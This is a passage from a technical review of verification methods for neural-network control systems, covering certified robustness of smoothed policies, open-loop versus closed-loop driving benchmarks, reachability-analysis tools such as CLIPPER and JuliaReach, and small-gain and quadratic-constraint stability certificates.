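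Kumar and colleagues therefore prove the bound differently. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing at random, and then work backwards from the last step. Once the history up to a given step is fixed, the perturbation at that step and any single perturbation after it together shift a Gaussian distribution by a fixed amount. The worst-case probability depends only on the length of this shift, so the adversary would do equally well using its whole remaining budget at the earlier step. Repeating the argument moves the entire budget to the first step, where there is no earlier noise to exploit.

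*CROP* contains a bound of the same form for the percentiles of the total reward. Its proof treats all the perturbations in a run as one fixed vector, so unlike the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, it does not cover an adversary that adapts.

Long runs are a problem for both bounds. If the adversary can use a perturbation of size 0.1σ at every step, its total budget is σ after 100 steps, 2σ after 400 and 3σ after 900. If the success probability is 95 per cent without an attack, the guaranteed minimum under attack is then 74, 36 and 9 per cent. In the experiments, the method gave useful guarantees for single rounds of Pong, which last about 100 steps, but Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates did not scale to the length of the full game.

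The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some combination of policy and environment reaches the bound exactly. But it does not account for damping by the plant. In a loop with a growth factor of 0.5, the effect of an early perturbation soon fades, yet the certificate counts the perturbation in full. This may be why attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed, although Kumar and colleagues note that the attacks may have been weak.

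The certificates are still informative on short tasks. On single rounds of Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under attack.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

Many driving systems now have scores from both kinds of test, so the two can be compared directly. The oldest component score is displacement error, the average distance between the path a network plans and the path the human driver took. Guan and colleagues conclude that such scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving, partly because they don't measure recovery from the system's own mistakes.

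NAVSIM is a newer open-loop benchmark. It takes a single four-second plan and checks it against recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. The score is

collisions × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12

Each term is a subscore, and higher is better. The first two measure whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault and stays on the drivable road. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero.

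Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. Eight systems had complete scores on both:

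| System | NAVSIM score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.90. NAVSIM puts 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the right order. The three pairs it gets wrong are all among the top five systems, and for those five alone the correlation is 0.6. The benchmark therefore separates strong systems from weak ones better than it ranks the strong ones, although five systems are too few for a reliable estimate.

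One of the mistakes may be noise, because SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim differ by about 6 points in the closed loop, and the same system can vary by about 5 points between runs. The other two involve SafeDrive, which fell from third place to fifth despite having the best subscores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both overtook it in the closed-loop ranking. They also used a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Traffic that reacts to the car may be a better explanation, but they didn't test it.

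Among the subscores, progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collision avoidance, which leaves little difference to rank them by, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

Small errors may also build up after the four seconds that NAVSIM covers. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2 per cent of its progress score in that time. On a longer route, it may miss a green light, wait through a full red phase and eventually run out of time. Wang and colleagues call this the "snowball effect" and propose it as a possible mechanism but have not tested it.

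Displacement error was a much worse predictor of the closed-loop score in the same comparison. The reported rank correlation between the two across seven systems is −0.36, which is not statistically significant, but the listed values give −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1, since a lower error should go with a higher score. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

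Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, ran both kinds of test on the same scenes. They reconstructed 15 real intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic recorded by roadside cameras. They then trained five models on 400 clips and evaluated them on a separate set:

| Model | Average displacement error | Success rate in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% |
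| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1.0% |

Displacement error identified the two weakest models but put UniAD third, although it drove best. This is compatible with the weak correlation in the other comparison, where six of the seven systems had errors between 0.73 and 1.01 metres, too close to rank them by this measure. The seventh, TCP, had by far the largest error and the lowest driving score.

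TCP's success rate also depends heavily on how the system uses the network's output. A version that follows a predicted path succeeded in 25.5 per cent of runs, while one that predicts the steering and pedal commands directly succeeded in 3 per cent. The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements, so even these closed-loop tests omit how other vehicles would react to the car.

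### Where component tests are useful

An open-loop test of a component can cover a set of scenes far faster than a closed-loop test, and it gives almost the same result every time. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, UniAD took 103 seconds per scene in the closed loop, so 200 scenes take almost six hours if run one after another. A developer can use open-loop tests to reject poor models early and run closed-loop tests only on the rest.

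Open-loop results depend on the choice of test scenes. AD-MLP planned well on nuScenes, an older set of mostly simple driving recordings, using the car's past motion and no camera input. On the busy intersections, however, its displacement error was more than three times that of any other model. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that open-loop tests are still somewhat useful when the scenes are hard enough.

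Component scores predict closed-loop performance more reliably when the systems being compared are alike. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a Waymo team that scaled up the data and computing power for a single family of networks. Within that family, the closed-loop failure rate fell with the open-loop error according to a power law, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. A lower test error is therefore stronger evidence of better driving when comparing versions of one system than when comparing competing systems.

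A component test can predict more if its designer takes the loop into account. The stop-sign study measured three attacks in four versions each. Averaged over the speeds tested, all versions with a success rate below 40 per cent at the critical distances caused violations in at most 15 per cent of runs, while all those above 50 per cent caused violations in at least 60 per cent. The success rate over all distances doesn't separate the two groups, because the original YOLO v2 attack scored 71.2 per cent and caused no violations. Choosing the critical distances required information about the car's braking and tracking as well as the detector.

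## Computing the set of states the loop can reach

A closed-loop test run covers one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, whereas reachability analysis covers every starting state in a chosen region and every disturbance within a chosen limit. For each step, it computes the reachable set, which contains every state the loop could occupy under those conditions. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no run under those conditions can enter one during the steps analyzed. Unlike the propagated distributions discussed earlier, reachable sets do not indicate how likely each state is.

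Tools can rarely compute the exact set. For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the loop can reach a given state (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, 2021). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and usually some extra states. A proof of safety based on this larger set is still valid, but a failed check is inconclusive because the overlap with the forbidden region may consist entirely of extra states.

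Each step of the analysis starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the analysis accumulates its own error. This error can grow without limit even when every deviation in the real loop shrinks to zero.

### One step of the calculation

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, set out the basic procedure:

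1. Take a box that contains all current states, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the network's output over the whole box.
3. Compute a new box that contains every next state, for any state in the old box, any action within the bounds and any allowed disturbance.
4. Check the new box against the forbidden states, then repeat from it.

Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, the policy is u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. A network with two neurons can represent this policy exactly:

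u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. These are the tightest possible bounds on the network's output. But step 3 adds the ranges of x and u, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. The true next state is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The computed bound grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about 58 after ten steps, while the true bound shrinks to about 0.001.

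The bound is so loose because the calculation kept the ranges of the state and the action but not the dependency between them. The bound therefore includes impossible combinations, such as a state of 1 with an action of +0.5. In the loop, a state of 1 always comes with an action of −0.5.

This loss is greatest for good controllers. For the earlier plant x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t with u = −kx, the bound grows by a factor of 1.1 + k per step instead of the true 1.1 − k. With k = 0.6, the factor is 1.7 instead of 0.5, and with k = 0.05, it is 1.15 instead of 1.05. Over 50 steps with the weaker controller, the bound grows about 1,080-fold, while the true range of states grows 11.5-fold. A better analysis can remove only the excess over this true growth.

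### The wrapping effect

Boxes can make the computed set grow even without a network or a lost dependency between state and action. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. The starting set is a square that extends from −1 to 1 along both axes. After one step, the true set is a smaller square standing on one corner, with its corners 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 from the centre. An upright box must extend that far along both axes to contain it. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that lie outside the true set.

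The box therefore grows by a factor of 1.27 per step. After ten steps it extends to about 11, while the true square extends to 0.35. This growth, called the wrapping effect, occurs whenever the dynamics turn a set into a shape that the chosen type of set can't represent. It occurs constantly with vehicles, because steering rotates the direction of motion.

Engineers compare the computed set with simulated runs, which show roughly how far the loop's states spread. If the set expands while the simulated runs converge, most of the expansion probably comes from the analysis rather than the loop. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the simulations may have missed a rare run that does spread.

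### Three sources of growth in interval bounds

Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the distance between the edges of the computed box and any true trajectory. For a plant in continuous time, and leaving out a similar term for disturbances, the distance after time t is at most

e^{ct} w + ℓ e_N (e^{ct} − 1)/c

Growth has three sources: c, the fastest rate at which the boxes expand; w, the initial distance, which depends on the width of the starting box; and e_N, the largest error in the verifier's bounds on the network. Here ℓ is how strongly the action affects the plant.

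With c = 0.5 per second and ℓ = 1, the starting distance grows by a factor of 148 over ten seconds, and the verifier's error is multiplied by 295. With c = −0.5 per second, the starting distance shrinks almost to zero over the same time, and the verifier's error is multiplied by only about 2. The error recursion follows the same pattern, with the network's action error in place of the verifier's error.

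The rate c is hard to compute for a loop with a network, so the paper also gives a simpler upper limit, the plant's own rate plus ℓ times a Lipschitz constant of the network's bounds. For a plant whose rate of change is u, with u = −0.5x, this limit is +0.5, while the true rate is −0.5. A Lipschitz constant is never negative, so the limit is the same whether the feedback corrects an error or enlarges it.

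### Linear bounds on the network

One remedy is to bound the network's output by linear functions of the state instead of by two numbers. CROWN, the verification method mentioned earlier for robust planning, does this by enclosing each neuron's output between two lines. If the input to a ReLU neuron ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line passes through (−1, 0) and (1, 1). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

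In the two-neuron example, these lines give a next state between −(1 − 0.5s) and 1 − 0.5s. The box keeps its size when s = 0 and halves, as the true set does, when s = 1. All of these choices are valid, so newer verifiers adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the final bound.

Linear bounds on a ReLU are loose only where the neuron's input range includes zero, because the ReLU is a straight line elsewhere. A wider box has more of these neurons and a larger gap between the bounds at each, so an analysis that starts to lose precision tends to lose it increasingly fast.

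*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the bend in each ReLU exactly by using sets that contain on/off variables, but the description of the set grows with the number of undecided neurons, which can increase at every time step. To keep the size under a limit, the paper also presents a version that replaces some exact ReLUs with the enclosing triangle. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses a simpler method that computes forward sets by linear programming. It applies only to linear plants, and Harapanahalli and colleagues call it computationally light but sometimes conservative.

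### Taylor models and zonotopes

Another remedy is to use shapes that can tilt and bend. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope only rotates the centre and the vectors, so the rotating square stays exact and ends at 0.35 after ten steps. Zonotopes also suit networks, because only the activation functions need to be approximated.

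Analyses of nonlinear plants usually describe the reachable states with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus a small interval that covers the remaining error. Unlike a zonotope, a Taylor model can represent a curved set. An analysis that uses one representation for the plant and the other for the network has to convert between them at every control cycle, and converting through boxes loses the dependencies between variables each time.

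Schilling and colleagues designed a conversion that loses less. In one of their examples, a state variable is

0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7

where a and b range from −1 to 1. The linear terms go into the zonotope unchanged. The curved term 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, so the method replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3. The result is 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3, which still records how the variable depends on a and b. The way back to a Taylor model is exact for this kind of zonotope. The algorithm also keeps the plant's Taylor model from the previous cycle and updates only the control inputs, so relations between state variables survive.

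They implemented this in JuliaReach and tested it on the 2021 problems of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. One problem is to prove that a network with 500 neurons steers a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with four state variables, into a small target region within 50 control cycles. JuliaReach completed the proof in 93 seconds, and an older tool, Sherlock, took 526. A third tool, NNV, which loses many dependencies between the plant and the network, ran out of memory.

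The advantage didn't hold on every problem. On TORA, a cart with a spring and a rotating weight, JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds and Sherlock took 30. The zonotope bounds on that network were coarse, so JuliaReach had to split the starting set into many pieces.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting box into smaller ones gives tighter bounds, and the union of the results still contains every reachable state. The number of pieces needed depends on how fast the bound grows. In the first example, cutting the starting interval into 58 pieces keeps the bound at about 1 after ten steps. Keeping it there for 20 steps takes about 3,300 pieces, because the bound for each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The number of pieces also grows with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box with n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is 16 for a unicycle with four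 variables and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve.

Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore split boxes only where and when the bounds get too wide. Their algorithm follows each box for a fraction of a control interval, estimates how wide it will be at the end, and goes back to divide it if the estimate exceeds a limit. It can also reuse the network bounds of a large box for the smaller boxes inside it, since bounding the network usually takes the most computation.

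The algorithm was tested on a simulated vehicle with four state variables over 1.25 seconds. With few calls to the network verifier, adaptive splitting reduced the volume of the final set from 1.99 to 1.69 and the computing time from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds. Allowing more verifier calls reduced the volume further, to 0.80 without adaptive splitting, but the computation then took 4.27 seconds. With adaptive splitting, one setting reached 0.79 in 3.33 seconds, and another took 2.64 seconds but gave a looser set, with a volume of 0.99.

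### Several steps at once

An analysis can also treat several steps as one function and draw a box only at the end. In the rotation example, ten steps turn the state by 450 degrees, which leaves a square upright again, so a single box drawn after all ten steps is exact at 0.35. Drawing a box after every five steps gives 0.70, and drawing one after every step gives 11.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses the term one-shot reachability for the extreme case, a single block that covers the whole horizon from the starting set. Longer blocks give tighter bounds because they avoid the error of a new enclosure at each step. But they contain one copy of the network per step, so a network with 500 neurons becomes a problem with 25,000 neurons over 50 steps. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*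 (2023) notes that short blocks are often easier to compute, but errors pass from block to block and may make the final set far too large.

This trade-off limits how much a user can gain from one remedy alone, and most current tools combine several.

### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies the linear bounds of network verifiers to the whole loop. It represents all the steps as one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for each step. Each nonlinear part of the plant gets a lower and an upper linear bound, just as each neuron does, so one calculation can cover both the network and the plant.

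CLIPPER first computes an ordinary box for each step. If a box fails the check, it bounds that step again as a linear function of the starting state and all disturbances so far, which preserves the dependencies between steps. If the result is still too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds the parts separately. CLIPPER can split the starting set, the range of a neuron's input, or the state at an intermediate step, and it picks the split it estimates will tighten the bound most.

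Splitting at intermediate steps helps because the bounds may start tight and loosen later. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on a rotating rigid body than splitting only the starting set. It took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

The tests used 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, converted to discrete time steps. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. CLIPPER also computed the reachable sets for the four problems where the property doesn't hold, to compare speed and precision, so it solved ten in total. CORA, which uses a curved form of zonotope, solved eight. CLIPPER failed on a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking task, and no other tool solved either one.

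On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13, and two older tools that encode the loop as an integer optimisation problem took 3,941 and 16,348. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both versions of a navigation task. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's advantage to wrapping, because CLIPPER still outputs each set as an upright box and the vehicle turns in these tasks. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often, which takes more time.

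CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests. On the unicycle, only 7 neuron inputs had a range that included zero in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the plant, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little on these problems.

### Working backward from the goal or the danger

A tool can also start from a target region and compute which states lead into it. With disturbances, it can compute two such sets. Suppose x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, where w_t is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the range from −0.3 to 0.3. Every state between −0.4 and 0.4 lands in the target whatever the disturbance, and every state between −0.8 and 0.8 lands there under at least one disturbance.

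A proof that the loop reaches a goal needs the "must" set, and the computed set has to lie inside the true one. A proof that the loop avoids a danger needs the "may" set, and the computed set has to contain the true one. Either proof is invalid if its containment does not hold.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute both "must" and "may" backward sets and combine them with a forward analysis. For the unicycle, the forward part covers 47 steps and the backward part covers 3. The loop reaches the goal if the forward set at step 47 lies inside the goal's "must" set. It avoids the unsafe region if none of the forward sets overlap that region and the last one also doesn't overlap the region's "may" set. Each part covers a shorter horizon, so its bounds have less time to grow.

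Running a network backward is difficult because the tool must start from a very large region of possible earlier states. FABRIC computes a loose "may" set over that region, uses the result as the new region, and repeats. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, this refinement made the set about 200 times smaller.

For a small unicycle network, the combined method proved the goal in 281 seconds and the safety property in 292. Forward analysis proved both in a single run of 1,303 seconds. On TORA, the combined method took 17 seconds in total and forward analysis took 2. On attitude control, the combined method was faster for safety but slower for the goal and slower overall. Backward analysis therefore saves time only on some of the harder problems. It is unknown how much advantage FABRIC has over current forward tools, because the comparison used an older forward method from the same group,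 and CLIPPER has since outperformed that method by a wide margin.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP gives a fairer picture of what the tools can do, because the developers run them on shared problems and the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. These are times in seconds for a proof by three of the tools:

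| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 × 5 layers | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| TORA, stay in region | 4 | 100 × 3 layers | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 64 × 3 layers | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 25 × 2 layers | 20 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
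| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 64 × 2 layers | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 64 × 2 layers | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 64 × 3 layers | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 256 × 2 layers | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |

Much of the variation comes from splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

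The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. An engineer can therefore speed up a proof more by changing the training than by changing the verification tool.

Balancing a pole on a cart was hard for a different reason, the number of control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and must hold the pole steady between seconds 8 and 10, so the analysis has to cover 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after every side of the starting region was shrunk to 40 per cent of its length, which left 2.6 per cent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative, which would make sense if every step adds some error.

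No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues blame its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. That can't be the whole explanation, since the set of states CORA computed grew uncontrollably while the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach did prove that the rule holds after halving the range of starting velocities.

The tools can also find violations. They all begin by simulating runs, and some then compute a small set that encloses a violating run, to rule out numerical error. Three tools used this method to show that a simple airplane model leaves its safe region. A double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" also violated its specification, which was stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

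A proof applies only to the exact loop the tool analysed. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its action continuously, although the benchmarks hold each action fixed until the next control step. Under this assumption, a single-pendulum controller violates its specification, but the other three tools proved that the controller satisfies it when each action is held. The discrete-time conversion in the CLIPPER tests also made this controller fail, along with two TORA controllers that pass in continuous time.

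The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark has a more serious gap. Its nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow the advice with different accelerations. The specification requires safety for every possible choice of acceleration, but the tools analysed only fixed rules, such as always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the loop is safe under the first rule and unsafe under the second. For 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe under both. These proofs still don't cover every possible choice, because bringing the aircraft as close together as possible at each step may not lead to the worst outcome over the whole encounter.

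The solved problems were essentially the same as in 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 to 14 minutes. Most of these time horizons are also short. At the lane-keeping car's control rate, 50 steps last half a second. A guarantee for unlimited time requires an invariant set.

### The taxiing aircraft

None of the competition's networks receives camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) covers that harder case, with a network that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error, but the network receives 128 pixel values.

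The analysis should bound the network's output only over images that the camera could plausibly record from a given position. Bounding it over every possible combination of 128 pixel values would be useless, because nearly all combinations look like random noise and could produce any steering command.

The study therefore used an image generator, a network that stands in for the camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same place. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs and a steering command as output. A tool can then bound the command over a box of positions, headings and extra numbers, use the equations of motion to bound the aircraft's next state, and repeat, as it would for a controller without a camera.

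Even this required drastic simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier study reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16. The original image generator was also too complex for the verification tool, so the study replaced it with a smaller network that imitated its images. The combined network has hidden layers of 256, 256, 8 and 8 neurons.

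The 2024 paper combines several control steps into one network, which avoids some of the error from repeated enclosures. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on one of that paper's examples, an emergency braking system that must stop a car before an obstacle. The generator produces an image from the distance and four extra numbers that can change at every step. The earlier method divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. It could combine at most three steps and left 3,868 cells undecided, meaning simulations found no crash but the method couldn't prove safety.

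In 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor, CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these cells safe and left 2,752 unresolved. One part of the method calculates, without using the network, how far the car would roll if the controller never braked. It marks a cell safe if the obstacle is further away than that.

Even a completed proof would cover only the generator's images. It would show that the aircraft stays on the runway if, at every position, the controller responds to the real image as it does to some image the generator can produce within the chosen range of extra numbers. Nobody has proved that this condition holds for a real camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

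A generator trained in clear weather may never produce a wet runway with reflections, and a printed adversarial patch is outside its range by design. The smaller imitation network can also produce images that differ from those of the generator it replaced. The proof covers only a controller that receives 128 pixel values, not one that uses the full image. If engineers could bound how much these differences change the steering command, they could add that bound to the analysis as a disturbance. They can measure the change on recorded images, but a finite set of recordings doesn't give a limit for every image the camera might take.

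## Bounding error growth with gains, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

Reachability analysis has to process every step, so most of the proofs in the 2026 competition cover 50 steps or fewer. Older methods from control theory involve finding a single condition that limits the state at every future step, but this condition doesn't give the state at any particular step.

### The small-gain theorem

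The gain of a system is the largest ratio of the size of its output signal to the size of its input signal. Let the size of a signal be its largest absolute value over time, and consider the plant

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t + w_t

with a starting state of zero. A constant input of 1 drives the state towards 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and no input of that size can drive it further, so the plant's gain is 2. Suppose the policy's gain is 0.4, so that |u_t| never exceeds 0.4|x_t|. Then, over any number of steps,

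max|x| ≤ 2(max|u| + max|w|) ≤ 0.8·max|x| + 2·max|w|

and rearranging gives max|x| ≤ 10·max|w|. The number of steps doesn't appear in the result, so the bound holds for an unlimited horizon.

The small-gain theorem is the general form of this argument. If two systems with finite gains form a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, bounded disturbances produce bounded signals. The condition g·s < 1 that Dean and colleagues used for camera-guided loops is a version of this theorem. If the gains are defined for differences between two runs instead of the signals themselves, the same argument gives incremental stability.

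In the example, the bound of 10 is exact for the policy u = +0.4x, which gives a growth factor of 0.9. For u = −0.4x the growth factor is 0.1, and the state never exceeds 1.11 times the largest disturbance. The two policies have the same gain, so a method that uses only the gain must give both the same bound.

The theorem can't certify the policy u = −0.8x because the product of the gains is 1.6. Yet this loop is stable, with a growth factor of −0.3 and a true bound of 1.43·max|w|. The policy u = +0.8x has the same gain but is unstable, with a growth factor of 1.3, so a certificate based only on gain would have to cover both policies. The theorem can't certify any policy on this plant with a gain of 0.5 or more.

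### An output bound and an invariant set

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, replaced the network's gain with a direct bound on its output. Suppose |w_t| is at most 0.1 and a network verifier proves that the action stays between −0.3 and 0.3 for every state between −0.8 and 0.8. From any of these states, the next state is at most 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 from zero, so it is also between −0.8 and 0.8. This range of states is therefore an invariant set, and this one calculation covers all future steps.

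The argument doesn't require a continuous policy. A network whose output switches abruptly between −0.3 and 0.3 has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound still holds. The theorem covers linear plants with several state variables, perturbations at every step, and a bounded mismatch between model and plant. Its conditions provably hold whenever the small-gain conditions hold.

An output bound still does not account for the direction of the feedback. For plants that are unstable without feedback, the method therefore splits the policy into a linear term and a remainder, treats the linear term as part of the plant, and bounds only the remainder. The split also helps with stable plants. The policy u = −0.8x is entirely linear, so the remainder is zero and the method gives the exact bound of 1.43.

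The main test used a linearised cart-pole, where a small network balances a pole while an adversary falsifies the measured angle. The small-gain method certified perturbations of up to 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to lean by 0.7 degrees, the new method certified perturbations 5.3 times as large, or about 0.07 degrees. The comparison even favoured the small-gain method, because Wang, Weng and Daniel estimated the Lipschitz constant from samples, which can only underestimate it.

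Random perturbations of up to 0.07 degrees moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees over a million steps, or about 5.6 hours of simulated time. A designed sequence of 2,500 perturbations within the same limit moved it by 0.44 degrees. Each perturbation in this sequence has the largest permitted size, and its sign is chosen so that its delayed effect adds to those of the others. This excites the loop's resonance, which a random sequence is very unlikely to do. The certificate guarantees that perturbations within this limit cause a lean of at most 0.7 degrees, so the true worst case lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

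This early result was for a linear plant and a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. Later methods keep more information about how the network and the plant interact, or check conditions on nonlinear plants directly.

### Quadratic constraints

A quadratic constraint is a quadratic expression in a function's input and output that is never negative. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, write it as

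[v; F(v)]ᵀ M [v; F(v)] ≥ 0 for every input v

where F is the function, M is a symmetric matrix and the brackets stack the input and output into one vector. A gain of 0.8 corresponds to the constraint 0.64x² − u² ≥ 0. This has no term in xu, which is the only term that changes when the action changes sign.

Suppose instead that the action always lies between 0 and −0.8x. Then −u(u + 0.8x) ≥ 0, and this constraint does contain xu. To prove stability without disturbances, take the change in x² over one step and add 1.25 times the constraint:

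(0.5x + u)² − x² − 1.25u(u + 0.8x) = −0.75x² − 0.25u²

The added term is never negative, so x² falls by at least 75 per cent at every step. This bound holds for u = −0.8x, which the small-gain theorem could not certify, and for every other policy, linear or not, that stays between the two limits. No larger fall can be guaranteed for all of them, because a policy that does nothing makes x² fall by exactly 75 per cent.

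The multiplier 1.25 makes the xu terms cancel. For larger systems, a computer searches for the multipliers together with a matrix P, where xᵀPx replaces x². Requiring the final expression to be negative for all x and u gives a linear matrix inequality, a condition on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Standard solvers can handle such conditions because the search is convex.

Engineers rarely know in advance that a network's action stays between two lines, so they usually write a constraint for each neuron. If the input to a ReLU neuron changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, so Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. The same holds for other common activation functions, such as tanh. Each neuron's output becomes a separate variable in the expression, so the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. A network with 20 layers of 50 neurons gives a matrix with more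 than 1,000 rows and about half a million distinct entries. With 80 layers, the matrix has about eight million distinct entries.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tighten the analysis by using properties of ReLU that other activation functions lack, and by linking the neurons' inputs and outputs at different time steps. They prove that linking more steps never worsens the best available gain bound. In a small example, their bounds were tighter than those from earlier constraints, but each added link makes the problem larger.

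### Conditions whose size does not grow with depth

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) split the large inequality into one for the plant and one for the network, linked by three smaller matrices. The first matrix covers terms in the network's input alone, the second covers terms in its output alone, and the third covers products of the two, like the xu term above. If the first two are multiples of the identity and the third is zero, the result is the small-gain condition, while other choices retain information about direction.

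The method first processes the network layer by layer, using an algorithm for estimating Lipschitz constants. The remaining conditions depend only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. The method then alternates between adjusting the linking matrices and reprocessing the network for up to ten rounds. It can fail to find a certificate even when one exists.

They measured the quality of the result by an incremental gain. A value of 6.5 means that if two runs receive different disturbances, the difference in their outputs is at most 6.5 times the difference in the disturbances, apart from the effect of different starting states. Here the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares. The table gives the best bound from each type of method for networks with 50 neurons per layer:

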